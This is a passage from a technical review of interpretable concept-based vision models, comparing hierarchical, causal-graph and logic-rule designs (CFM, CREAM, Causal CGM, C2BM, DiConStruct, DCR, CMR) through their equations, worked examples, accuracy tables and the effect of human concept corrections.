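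Wang and Paschke also replaced the concepts with random dictionary phrases, which should be useless. With 64 phrases in total, the flat model still classified 89.8% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 76.0% for the CFM. When every node of the CFM had 64 phrases of its own, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The tree limits this misuse of concepts by leaving few of them at each node, so it offers little protection when each node has many.

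The same shortage explains most of why the CFM is less accurate than the linear classifier. When Wang and Paschke gave each node the whole CLIP vector instead of its concepts, the tree reached 72.1% on CUB, almost the same as the linear classifier, so routing itself reduces accuracy only slightly. But with a fixed total number of concepts, deeper trees were less accurate, because each node had fewer concepts and errors accumulated along the path. For the main comparisons, Wang and Paschke pruned their trees to four branching points, or five for ImageNet.

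### Below an error near the top

A CFM can still predict the correct class after a mistake near the top. Suppose the learned constants are equal, and the first node assigns 0.4 to the correct branch and 0.6 to the wrong one. If the next node assigns 0.9 to the correct class, that class scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. It wins if no class in the wrong branch gets more than half of that branch's probability, because those classes then score at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

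Nodes in the wrong branch can assign probabilities just as high as those in the right one. For example, Wang and Paschke's model classified a picture of a parking meter as a reel. The second node gave 69% to "Everyday Objects & Apparel" and 31% to "Structures & Vehicles". The node below "Everyday Objects & Apparel" then gave "reel" a probability of 99%. That node has to divide all its probability among its own classes, so it cannot indicate that the image belongs elsewhere. Leaving aside the learned constants, no class in the other branch could score above 0.31, however well its concepts fitted the picture.

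The path makes the doubtful step easy to find, since 69% is low compared with the 99% or more at most steps in Wang and Paschke's examples. The concepts are less helpful for understanding that step, as the most active ones on the path included "tactical utility belt" and "rows of stop knobs". Wang and Paschke did not test whether correcting such concepts would move the image to the correct branch.

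Evidence can also flow upwards, which lets a clear detail rescue its parent. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, extend the concept embedding model with sub-concepts that can occur only when their parent is present, or only when it is absent. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the highest probabilities among these two kinds of sub-concept, the parent's probability is

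$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p^+ + 1 - p^-).$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "contains onions" and 0.3 to the most likely sub-concept of "no vegetables", it assigns 0.8 to "contains vegetables". *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) presents a version with deeper trees, which computes the parent's probability separately but can still update it when a person confirms a sub-concept. Correcting the sub-concepts often improved this version's predictions, but some corrections had no effect or made them worse. The designer supplies only the top-level concepts here, and an algorithm finds the sub-concepts in the embeddings.

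### What a wrong or missing edge costs

An unnecessary edge does limited damage because training can reduce its weight to almost nothing, though it may let the model exploit an accidental correlation. Training cannot add a missing edge, however much data is used. If the garment designer adds the season concepts but forgets to connect them to the classes, for example, the network might recognise winter clothes perfectly and still be unable to tell a pullover from a shirt.

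Missing edges between concepts are less harmful in CREAM, because each concept keeps a hidden input that can draw on the whole image. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced their graph for the faces with one that an algorithm discovered, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 79.6%, a change smaller than the variation between runs with the discovered graph. A designer therefore cannot rely on accuracy to reveal a wrong edge between concepts. The error would show up in which other concepts change when a user corrects one.

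The wrong structure lowers accuracy more when the relations form a tree. When Wang and Paschke grouped the classes at random, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.4 on CUB, even though they chose new concepts to suit the random trees.

A hand-made hierarchy may also fail to cover the concepts that matter. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) added parent–child links from WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning, to a label-free CBM, so that switching off a parent would also switch off its children. The links had no measurable benefit. Only 101 of the 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 appeared in WordNet, and none of the concepts that contributed most to the predictions had children there.

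Their own model takes its hierarchy from the geometry of a pretrained network, in which a general concept occupies a wide cone and more specific concepts lie inside it. Correcting its concepts fixed 19% more of the wrong predictions than in the label-free CBM. But this hierarchy also has gaps. On a collection of scenes, the parent was active for 84% of active child concepts at the most lenient setting and 17% at the strictest, compared with 63% and 8% for the label-free CBM.

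When designers know only some of the relations, Kalampalikis and colleagues advise them to specify those and leave the remaining concepts connected in both directions. This avoids deleting a useful relation, but each extra edge is one more possible influence for a person to consider.

They also offer a side-channel, which gives each class one unnamed input computed from the image. It raised accuracy on the garments without season concepts from 57.1% to 92.4%, recovering nearly all the information that the concepts lacked. But corrections do not change the side-channel, so a person who confirms that a garment is a top still cannot tell the model that it is a pullover and not a shirt.

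## Directed graphs of concepts, causal claims and do-interventions

CREAM's arrows only limit which concepts the network may use, but other researchers read the arrows in their graphs as causes. If a model's graph has arrows from smoking to bronchitis and from bronchitis to breathlessness, a person can use the model to predict how a patient would breathe if they had never smoked. The prediction may be true of the patient, or it may describe only the model's calculations.

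### Structural causal models

Causal graphs get their meaning from the structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each variable $v_i$ has an equation,

$$v_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i,\, u_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for its parents, the variables with an arrow into $v_i$. The exogenous term $u_i$ collects every influence from outside the model, such as an infection in the case of bronchitis. The arrows form a directed acyclic graph.

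A do-intervention, written $do(v_i = \kappa)$, replaces the equation for $v_i$ with the constant $\kappa$. This cuts every arrow into $v_i$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. Variables downstream of $v_i$ may therefore change, but its causes cannot.

Setting a concept to a value is different from observing that value. A doctor who finds that a patient has bronchitis has more reason to suspect smoking, and the SCBM and the other models of statistical dependence make this kind of inference. But infecting someone with bronchitis doesn't make them a smoker, so $do(\text{bronchitis} = 1)$ leaves "smoker" unchanged.

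A counterfactual question is about a particular case, for example how this patient would have breathed without smoking, given what the doctor observed. To answer it, Pearl's method infers the exogenous terms from the observations, applies the do-intervention, and recomputes the affected variables while keeping those terms fixed.

### A graph of the model or a graph of the world

A network might infer smoking from lung cancer, and then a heart attack from smoking. A graph of its reasoning would correctly have an arrow from lung cancer to smoking, even though the biological cause runs the other way. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish explaining a network's reasoning from finding real-world causes. The paper aims for causal transparency, which means that users can answer do-questions and counterfactual questions about the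 network's own inference.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* aims for causal reliability, a more demanding standard that also requires the graph to match the causes in the world. A model that uses a handwritten digit's value and colour to decide whether it is even can be perfectly transparent, but it is not causally reliable because colour does not affect parity.

### Two copies of every concept

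The Causal Concept Graph Model (Causal CGM) of Dominici and colleagues learns its graph from labelled data. It doesn't fix in advance which variables are concepts and which is the task, so any variable may depend on any other, and the dependencies can be circular. If lipstick depends on makeup and makeup on lipstick, the network cannot compute either first.

The solution is to give each variable a copy. From the image, the encoder computes the copy's activation, which is the probability that the variable is true, and an embedding $\mathbf{v}'_j$ of the same kind as in a CEM. The network then predicts each variable from the copies of all the others:

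$$\hat v_i = f_i\big(\{a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}'_j\}_{j \neq i}\big),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the learned weight of the edge from $j$ to $i$. For this step, training fills the copies with the true labels, so no prediction has to wait for another and every $f_i$ can learn at the same time.

The edge weights start from the conditional entropy between the labels,

$$H(v_i \mid v_j) = -\sum_{b,\,c} p(v_i = b,\, v_j = c)\, \log p(v_i = b \mid v_j = c),$$

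which is the average uncertainty about $v_i$ that remains once $v_j$ is known. Suppose that four of ten birds are yellow, and that two of these four have the only yellow crowns. Knowing whether a bird is yellow leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty about its crown, while knowing its crown leaves 0.65 bits about whether it is yellow. Dominici and colleagues chose this starting point because it differs between the two directions.

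However, the difference has little to do with causes. It always equals $H(v_i) - H(v_j)$, so it depends only on how evenly each label splits the data. The entropy is also lowest for the most closely related pairs, yet the model later discards the edges with the lowest weights. The paper doesn't explain how a low entropy becomes a strong edge.

The model sets every weight below a threshold $\gamma$ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.1 and is itself learned. For $k$ variables, a penalty then discourages cycles:

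$$\mathrm{Tr}\Big[\big(I + \tfrac{\beta}{k}\, A \odot A\big)^k\Big] - k.$$

The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, grows with every path that leads from a variable back to itself. With two variables, $\beta = 1$, and weights $a$ and $b$ on the edges in the two directions, the penalty is $a^2b^2/2$, which is zero if either edge is absent. If a cycle remains after training, the model deletes the weakest edges in it until the graph is acyclic.

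### Unfolding the graph

At test time the model doesn't have the true labels, so it follows the order of the acyclic graph. It predicts the variables without parents from the image, uses them to predict their children, and continues to the end of the graph. Dominici and colleagues prove that the model can reuse the functions it learned on the copies. A copy and its original are the same variable, so a function that predicts lipstick from the copy of "attractive" can also predict it from "attractive" itself.

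During training, each function received the correct values of its parent concepts, but at test time it receives predictions that may be wrong, so errors could build up along a chain. On a synthetic dataset, training with one, two or three steps of unfolding gave accuracies of 85.0%, 83.8% and 85.0%, so training on longer chains made no clear difference there.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all the concepts and the task. Checkmark is a synthetic dataset with four variables, and dSprites consists of simple coloured shapes. For the version with a supplied graph, an existing causal discovery algorithm inferred the causal arrows from patterns in the labels. The algorithm was too slow for CIFAR-10 because that dataset has many concepts.

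| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 90.2 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 94.9 |
| Plain CBM | 90.3 | 99.6 | 79.0 | 92.2 |
| CEM | 89.1 | 99.5 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
| Causal CGM, supplied graph | 89.4 | 99.4 | 78.4 | – |
| Causal CGM, learned graph | 88.2 | 99.4 | 78.2 | 93.3 |

Adding the graph lowers accuracy by up to about two percentage points compared with a plain CBM, and the Causal CGM is ahead only on CIFAR-10. Dominici and colleagues wanted to make the reasoning visible while keeping accuracy close to that of the other models, rather than to improve it.

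Corrections had a larger effect. The researchers first distorted the CelebA images so that the models made more mistakes, then corrected concepts and measured the accuracy of the variables that nobody had corrected. After seven corrections, this accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points in the Causal CGM. The plain CBM and the CEM gained a similar amount only once all the concepts were correct, because correcting one concept in these models never changes another. The graph also shows which concepts can affect the task. For a comparable improvement on the task, the Causal CGM needed three or four corrections, the CEM ten and the plain CBM eleven.

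The Causal CGM received corrections first for the concepts with the most descendants, while the other models received them first for the concepts they predicted worst. Results with the learned graph varied more between runs because training produced different graphs. On CIFAR-10, the plain CBM performed better once every concept was correct, partly because the Causal CGM's vectors were still affected by the image's distortion.

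### Asking the model what would change

One counterfactual from the paper starts with a smiling face that the model classifies as not attractive and as wearing no lipstick or heavy makeup. Setting "wearing lipstick" to true changes the model's predictions for "attractive" and "heavy makeup" to true as well. This reveals an association the model learned from CelebA, which an auditor could use to decide whether the model is acceptable.

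The effect of setting lipstick to true depends on the graph. In the supplied graph, lipstick leads to "attractive" and both lead to "heavy makeup", so changing lipstick can affect both. In the graph that the Causal CGM learned, the arrows run from heavy makeup to "attractive" and from there to lipstick, so setting lipstick to true could not change either. The two versions differ in accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

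On dSprites, the true causes are known because Dominici and colleagues wrote the rules. A heart on the right side of the image is always large, and a heart at the top is always red. The model's accuracy was 99.4%, but its learned graph left out the effect of position and reversed one of the relations, inferring shape from size. Changing the size in this model can therefore change the shape, but not vice versa.

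Dominici and colleagues reply that this is not an error by their standard, because the graph shows how the model reasons. Several graphs can be valid because several models can solve the same task. They suggest training more than one model, inspecting the graphs and choosing a model with the desired properties, such as fairness. They add that people may not want a model to copy the causal relations found in a biased world. This is a reasonable defence of the graph as an audit tool, but it also means that readers can't learn the real causes or effects of wearing lipstick from the lipstick example.

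Training also partly determines the sizes of the effects. The loss includes a small term that rewards the model when switching one concept changes the others. On dSprites, this term raised the average effect of one variable on another from 6.9 to 17.5 percentage points and left accuracy almost unchanged.

### Blocking an influence

A user who wants "attractive" to have no influence on a prediction can fix every child of "attractive" with a do-intervention, which stops changes to "attractive" from affecting the prediction. Dominici and colleagues call this blocking. They measured the effect of a concept on a label as the average change in the label's probability when the concept switches from false to true. Blocking reduced this effect to exactly zero on all four datasets. In plain CBMs and CEMs, between 98% and 106% of the effect remained, because each concept has its own connection to the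 task.

The effect after blocking is zero by design, since a signal cannot travel along an arrow that has been removed. The reduction therefore equals the effect before blocking, which was 34 percentage points on dSprites but only 0.04 on CelebA with the learned graph.

### Linear equations with weights from the input

The Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Model (C2BM) takes its graph as given. For each concept, the encoder computes a vector that plays the role of the exogenous term. Concepts without parents come directly from their vectors. Every other concept is a weighted sum of its parents, followed by a function that keeps the result in the range of a probability:

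$$v_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathrm{pa}_i} \theta_{ij}(x)\, v_j\Big).$$

The weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ differ for each input. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another computation, produces them from the vector of concept $i$. A person can thus read each step as a simple sum, while the model as a whole can represent nonlinear relations.

Suppose the encoder gives "smoker" an activation of 0.8 for a patient. The hypernetwork assigns a weight of 0.7 to the arrow from smoker to bronchitis and 0.9 to the arrow from bronchitis to breathlessness. Without $\sigma$, the model would compute $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ for bronchitis and $0.9 \times 0.56 = 0.504$ for breathlessness.

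| | Smoker | Bronchitis | Breathlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.504 |
| do(smoker = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(smoker = 0) and do(bronchitis = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| do(smoker = 1) and do(bronchitis = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Setting smoker to 0 removes the predicted bronchitis and therefore the breathlessness. Fixing bronchitis at 1 then cuts the arrow from smoker to bronchitis, so breathlessness is 0.9 whether or not the patient smokes.

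*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* treats an ordinary correction as a do-intervention that sets a concept to its true value. This discards the evidence that the correction provides about the concept's causes. If a doctor confirms bronchitis, for example, the C2BM leaves its prediction for "smoker" at 0.8, although the diagnosis makes smoking more likely. CREAM has the same limitation.

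Within this limit, the interventions worked well. Correcting concepts level by level, from the top of the graph down, improved the C2BM's later concepts more than those of plain CBMs, CEMs and SCBMs. This order suits a model that passes corrections down the graph. The advantage was in the intermediate concepts, since single corrections improved task performance about as much in every model.

### Finding the concepts and the edges

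Experts can supply the graph, but the paper also describes an automatic pipeline. If a dataset has no concept labels, a language model proposes concepts. For chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, the researchers asked GPT-4o for relevant features. They then dropped phrases longer than 50 characters, near-duplicates, and concepts that matched none of the training images. A version of CLIP trained on medical images supplied the labels.

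A causal discovery algorithm called Greedy Equivalence Search then builds a graph from the labels. It starts with no edges, repeatedly adds whichever edge most improves a statistical score, then removes edges as long as this raises the score. An edge stays undirected if the data don't determine its direction.

The pipeline uses the language model to resolve these remaining cases. For each undirected edge, it searches the web and a collection of scientific abstracts and selects the five most relevant passages. It then prompts the model to choose whether changing concept A changes concept B, changing B changes A, or neither. It repeats the prompt ten times and takes the most common answer. If that answer is "neither", it deletes the edge.

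The researchers tested the pipeline on coloured digits and five published networks with known edges. The networks cover lung disease (Asia), signalling between proteins in human cells (Sachs), car insurance, patient monitoring (Alarm) and hail forecasts (Hailfinder). The table shows the number of wrong edges, including missing and undirected ones. In the plain CBM's graph, every concept points directly to the task.

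| | True edges | Plain CBM | Causal discovery | With the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asia | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

Causal discovery contributed most of the final graphs' accuracy, except on Sachs. There the algorithm found all 17 true edges but directed none of them, so each counted as an error. This can be inferred from a second measure in the paper, which weights errors by severity. Finding a true edge without its direction is the mildest error and adds 0.2 to the score, and the algorithm scored 3.4, which is 17 times 0.2. The language model then directed ten of the edges correctly. Its final score of 1.83 implies that it deleted six true edges, at 0.25 each, and reversed one, at 0.33.

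On Hailfinder, the language model changed nothing. The number of errors was the same for three language models and four ways of phrasing the question. The pipeline queries the language model only about undirected edges, so it never changes an arrow that the discovery algorithm has placed or adds an edge that the algorithm missed.

### Biased digits and biased hiring

On most datasets, the C2BM predicted the task about as accurately as a black-box network. This held even when the researchers reduced the Asia network to one concept, "smoker", and the task, breathlessness. The C2BM then reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for the black-box network and 56.0% for a plain CBM with a linear task predictor. Smoking alone predicts breathlessness too weakly to explain this result, so the input-dependent weights must have carried much of the evidence.

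The experiment with coloured digits tested whether a better graph protects against an accidental correlation. In training, every odd digit was green and every even digit was red or blue, and the test images reversed the pattern. All the models failed at first because their encoders had learned to rely on colour. The discovery algorithm had also added an edge between colour and parity, but the language model removed it. When the researchers then supplied the correct digit, the C2BM identified its parity about 90% of the time, a larger improvement than in any other model. In the other models, colour still affected the prediction and could outweigh the corrected digit.

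A person who knows the digit is a seven also knows it is odd, so the correction saved them no work. The test shows that a C2BM with the right edges gives a correct answer more weight. Some errors remained, probably because the weights still came from the misled encoder.

The fairness test used an invented hiring decision on CelebA. A film role requires a pointy nose, but the hiring manager favours attractive people. The researchers defined "qualified" as being attractive or wearing both heavy makeup and lipstick, and "should be hired" as being qualified and having a pointy nose. They fixed "qualified" and measured how much "attractive" still affected the decision. The effect fell to 0.0 percentage points in the C2BM and from 30.9 to 14.8 in the SCBM, but rose from 12.3 to 21.9 in a plain CBM with a linear task predictor.

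As with the Causal CGM, the zero follows from the graph, because the only path from "attractive" to the decision runs through "qualified". Fixing "qualified" also gives every applicant the same value for that concept, which does no harm here because the concept contains only the manager's bias. In real hiring, it would combine bias with relevant information such as experience, and fixing it would remove both. The test also switches the concept "attractive" but not the photograph, so it would not detect an influence of the face on the weights.

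### Several graphs for the same data

The language model is there because observational data alone usually cannot settle which way the arrows point. Consider three graphs for the smoking example:

| Graph | What do(bronchitis = 1) can change |
|---|---|
| smoker → bronchitis → breathlessness | Breathlessness |
| smoker ← bronchitis ← breathlessness | Smoker |
| smoker ← bronchitis → breathlessness | Both |

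All three graphs imply that smoking and breathlessness are unrelated among people with the same bronchitis status, and they imply no other independence. With suitable probabilities, each can therefore produce exactly the same records, so adding more patients would not help to tell them apart. But each graph implies a different result from intervening on bronchitis. An unrecorded common cause, such as air pollution, would add further possibilities. The discovery algorithm assumes that no such cause exists, and *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* leaves hidden causes to future work.

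Background knowledge can settle the direction if it is correct. But a language model may repeat a textbook error, and asking it ten times does little to catch the error when all ten answers rest on the same training and passages. The result on Sachs depended heavily on the passages. Without them, GPT-4o left 12 wrong edges instead of 7. For this network, the researchers themselves provided the documents, apparently including the article that first published the network. The experiment therefore measures how well a language model extracts known causes from text, and no such article would exist for a new scientific question.

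The language model had not simply memorised the networks, though. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about every pair of variables, without causal discovery or added passages, it made 20 errors on Sachs, slightly more than the 18 expected from guessing. The wording of the question may be one reason. Changing a distant cause also changes its effect, so the model may have drawn edges from distant causes as well as direct ones. Newer language models direct the edges better. In a later comparison, GPT-5 left an average of 3 wrong edges on Sachs, while GPT-4o left 8.5.

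The paper acknowledges that biased documents or data would make the graph less reliable, but says it would still be closer to the truth than the flat graph of a plain CBM. The edge counts support this for the five networks. Even with only 100 data points, the pipeline made fewer errors than the flat graph on each, for example 15 against 23 on Sachs and 56 against 117 on Hailfinder.

As with the Graph CBM, accuracy is a poor test of whether the edges are correct. The researchers reversed, added and removed edges in the graphs. As the share of altered edges rose from 5% to 100%, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 65.0% on Sachs and from 74.0% to 72.4% on Hailfinder. They present this as robustness, and they prove that a C2BM can approximate any prediction with any graph, because the hypernetwork can adjust the weights to compensate.

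### An intervention in the model and one in the world

A correct set of arrows doesn't guarantee correct answers to do-questions, because the answers also depend on the weights. In one worked example from the Asia network, the C2BM gives lung cancer a probability of 0.99 and still predicts no breathlessness. This is because the arrow to breathlessness from "either", which means tuberculosis or lung cancer, has a strongly negative weight for this patient. The arrow runs in the right direction, but with the same weights, setting "either" to false would make breathlessness more likely.

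*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* states that the C2BM approximates the results of the true equations without identifying them, and argues that this approximation and the graph are enough for reliable interventions. But the weights were trained to reproduce what happened to the patients in the data, and a weight that fits an observed patient may be wrong for the same patient after an intervention.

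The exogenous terms raise a related problem. In a structural causal model, $u_i$ represents influences from outside the model, so it stays the same when someone intervenes. The C2BM and the Causal CGM both compute $u_i$ from the input. If the input is a smoker's chest X-ray, the image already shows the effects of smoking. Setting "smoker" to 0 changes that concept, but the model still uses vectors and weights computed from the smoker's X-ray.

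The experiments could have tested do-questions more directly. The researchers drew 10,000 cases from each of five published networks, which include the probabilities for every variable. With these probabilities, they could also have computed the true result of any intervention and compared it with the C2BM's answer. The paper instead reports wrong edges, task accuracy and the benefit of corrections. The inputs in these tests were encoded concept values mixed with an equal share of random noise, not data from patients or proteins. For the real photographs and X-rays, nobody knows the true graph.

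### Explaining a black-box network afterwards

The Causal CGM and the C2BM replace the black-box network. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) keeps it to make the decisions and explains them with a surrogate, a separate causal model trained to imitate the black-box score. An expert or a causal discovery algorithm has to provide the concept graph. The surrogate adds up the influence of each concept's parents, much as the C2BM does, and finally estimates the black-box score.

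Moreira and colleagues tested the surrogate on two tasks, recognising warblers in photographs of birds and detecting fraudulent card payments. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the other birds, the black-box network found 79.1% of the warblers, while a jointly trained CBM found 67.3%. For the payments, the figures were 63.4% and 47.5%. The surrogate doesn't change the black-box network's decisions, so users keep the network's higher detection rates.

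The best surrogates had a fidelity of 98.8% on the birds and 99.3% on the payments, meaning their scores differed from the black-box scores by about one percentage point on average. Moreira and colleagues attribute this high fidelity to the fact that these versions receive the black-box score as an input when they compute their edge weights. Versions with one fixed set of weights reached about 94% and 97%, roughly the same as a plain CBM trained to imitate the same scores, so the causal graph did little to improve fidelity.

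DiConStruct handles the exogenous terms more carefully. Moreira and colleagues point out that counterfactuals are unsound if these terms depend on one another, because that would indicate a cause missing from the graph. Some versions therefore train a second network to detect such dependence and penalise the surrogate when the network finds it. The penalty hardly affected fidelity. However, the terms still come from the input, so the penalty does not ensure that they are unaffected by the concepts.

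Moreira and colleagues explain a single decision by setting one concept in the surrogate to true or false and measuring the change in the score. For one payment, "suspicious device" had the largest influence. They call the change the concept's total effect, but they describe holding the other concepts fixed while computing it. In the smoking example, that would give smoking zero effect on breathlessness, because it acts only through bronchitis.

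Dominici and colleagues object that a surrogate can match a network's predictions without sharing its reasoning. For example, the black-box network may have recognised a warbler from the foliage behind it, while the surrogate reaches the same score from wing colour. Moreira and colleagues expect a surrogate to reveal the network's biases by copying them, but this works only if the named concepts can express those biases. A surrogate also can't be used to correct the black-box decision, because changing one of the surrogate's concepts does not change that decision.

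## Logical rules from concepts to predictions

The C2BM and DiConStruct's surrogate both add up the weighted influences of a concept's parents. With fixed weights, each concept counts for or against a prediction in the same way, whatever values the other concepts take. Some predictions depend on a combination of concepts, which a logical rule can state directly.

### Where a weighted sum fails

The standard example is exclusive or, the XOR task from the CEM experiments, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. Suppose a linear task predictor computes $s = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + b$ and answers "yes" when $s$ is positive. The four possible inputs require

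$$b < 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b < 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, but adding the outer two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$, so no weights satisfy both.

A larger test is MNIST-Addition, where a model must add the digits shown in two handwritten images. The concepts are the ten possible digits for each image. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) treated each of the 19 possible sums as a separate yes-or-no question and counted a pair of images as correct only if all 19 answers were right. A linear task predictor scored 0.00%, while one with three hidden layers scored 97.41%. The question "is the sum 9?" leads to the same contradiction as XOR, because 0 + 9 and 9 + 0 equal 9 but 0 + 0 and 9 + 9 do not.

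This failure depends on treating each of the 19 possible sums as a separate question. A linear predictor that scores all 19 sums and picks the highest can add perfectly. For digits $a$ and $b$, it gives each sum $s$ the score $2s(a+b) - s^2$, which is highest at $s = a + b$.

A task predictor with hidden layers can also learn XOR, but readers can't tell what it has learned by looking at its weights, whereas they can read the rule "$c_1$ and not $c_2$, or $c_2$ and not $c_1$" directly.

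### "And", "or" and "not" between 0 and 1

Ordinary logic works only with true and false, but a concept encoder outputs numbers such as 0.9. Fuzzy logic extends the logical operations to every value between 0 and 1. It has several versions, two of which appear repeatedly in these models.

| | Minimum version | Product version |
|---|---|---|
| not $x$ | $1 - x$ | $1 - x$ |
| $x$ and $y$ | $\min(x, y)$ | $xy$ |
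| $x$ or $y$ | $\max(x, y)$ | $x + y - xy$ |

Both versions give the same results as ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1. The operations are also differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can train a network through them.

If the encoder gives a fruit 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.2 for "round", then "not round" is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The rule "a banana is yellow and not round" has the value $\min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8$ in the minimum version and $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ in the product version.

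The minimum depends only on the weakest condition. If a person confirms that the fruit is yellow, the minimum stays at 0.8, while the product rises from 0.72 to 0.8. Products shrink as rules get longer, so ten conditions at 0.9 each give a product of 0.35 but a minimum of 0.9. The product is the probability that all the conditions hold if the concepts are independent given the image, as a plain CBM assumes.

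### Writing a rule for each input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) presented the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which builds a new rule for every input. A concept embedding model first produces a truth value $c_i$ and an embedding for each concept. For each class, two small networks then take the embeddings as input. The role network returns $\phi_i$, which is near 1 if the concept should appear in the rule as it is and near 0 if it should be negated. The relevance network returns $\psi_i$, which is near 1 if the concept matters and near 0 if the rule should leave it out.

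DCR evaluates the rule on the truth values alone:

$$\ell_i = (\phi_i \Leftrightarrow c_i), \qquad \hat y = \bigwedge_i\, (\neg\psi_i \vee \ell_i).$$

The symbols $\neg$, $\vee$ and $\wedge$ stand for "not", "or" and "and". The double arrow measures agreement, so $\ell_i$ equals $c_i$ when the role is 1 and $1 - c_i$ when it is 0. An irrelevant concept contributes a 1, which doesn't change the result of an "and".

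For the fruit, with a third concept "soft", the calculation is:

| | Soft | Round | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth value $c_i$ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Role $\phi_i$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance $\psi_i$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After applying the role | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| After applying the relevance | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In their experiments, Barbiero and colleagues used the minimum version, which gives 0.8. The model can display the rule as "banana if yellow and not round".

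The model's roles and relevances fall between 0 and 1, so the displayed rule is a rounded version of the one the model used. Barbiero and colleagues found that the two gave different labels in at most 0.02% of cases for the rules they list. This close agreement is less impressive than it looks because it follows from the arithmetic. With minimums and maximums, rounding the inputs at 0.5 gives the same answer as rounding the result.

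The relevance scores compete with one another, and a user can adjust a parameter to make the rules shorter or longer. Rules averaged two concepts on XOR and 13.6 on a dataset of molecules, where a decision tree used 4.8.

On MNIST-Addition, DCR learned from the sums alone and reached 97.4% accuracy. To keep it from encoding the digits only in its embeddings, Barbiero and colleagues had to force the network to assign one digit to each image and train a second task predictor on those assignments alone. The rules collected from 10,000 training examples then formed an addition table that was correct except for one entry, 3 + 6 = 8, which the model had used once. Because the training data had no digit labels, the researchers had to work out which concept stood for which digit.

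### Choosing from a fixed memory

The rules DCR produced for past inputs are only a guide to its next prediction, because it may produce a different rule for the next input. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of these rules may not match the model's exact reasoning.

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) of Debot and colleagues addresses this with a rulebook, which holds a limited number of learned rules for each class. Every concept has one of three roles in a rule: positive, negative or irrelevant. The rules are fixed after training. For each input $x$, a neural selector assigns a probability $p(s \mid x)$ to each rule $s$, and the prediction is

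$$\hat y = \sum_s p(s \mid x) \prod_i v_{si},$$

where $v_{si}$ is $c_i$ if the concept is positive in rule $s$, $1 - c_i$ if it is negative, and 1 if it is irrelevant. Barbiero (2025), in the lecture *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, works through this product for a rule of the form "not $C_1$ and $C_2$" with the values 0.2 and 0.9, which gives 0.72 as above. Suppose the rulebook also has a rule for unripe bananas, "not yellow and not round", worth $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. If the selector gives the two rules probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction is $0.9 \times 0.72 + 0.1 \times 0.08 = 0.66$.

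Training also rewards rules that resemble the positive examples for which the selector chooses them. If all the bananas for which it chooses a rule are yellow, "yellow" should be positive in that rule rather than irrelevant. If a concept is present in some of the examples and absent in others, the reward favours making it irrelevant.

Debot and colleagues compared CMR with other models, all using hard concepts to limit leakage. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the second column, the models had no concepts for the digits 0 and 1. The CelebA task was to get three attributes right at once. The task in the last column was to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative.

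| Model | Digit sums | Digit sums, no 0 or 1 | CelebA | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, linear | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 45.2 |
| CBM, three hidden layers | 97.4 | 72.5 | 50.3 | 83.7 |
| CEM | 92.4 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 83.3 |
| DCR | 90.7 | 92.2 | 35.7 | 67.3 |
| CMR | 97.3 | 94.7 | 63.2 | 85.1 |
| Black-box | 83.3 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 88.7 |

CMR came close to the best model in each column, while DCR fell below even the linear CBM on CelebA. The bird data were hard for every model. Debot and colleagues used ten species and measured AUC, where chance is 50%. CMR reached 60.1%, DCR reached 50.0%, and an ensemble of decision trees applied to a CBM's concepts reached 63.0%.

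On digit sums with all the concepts, CMR recovered every true rule in every run. On coloured digits, it learned that colour is irrelevant to whether a digit is even.

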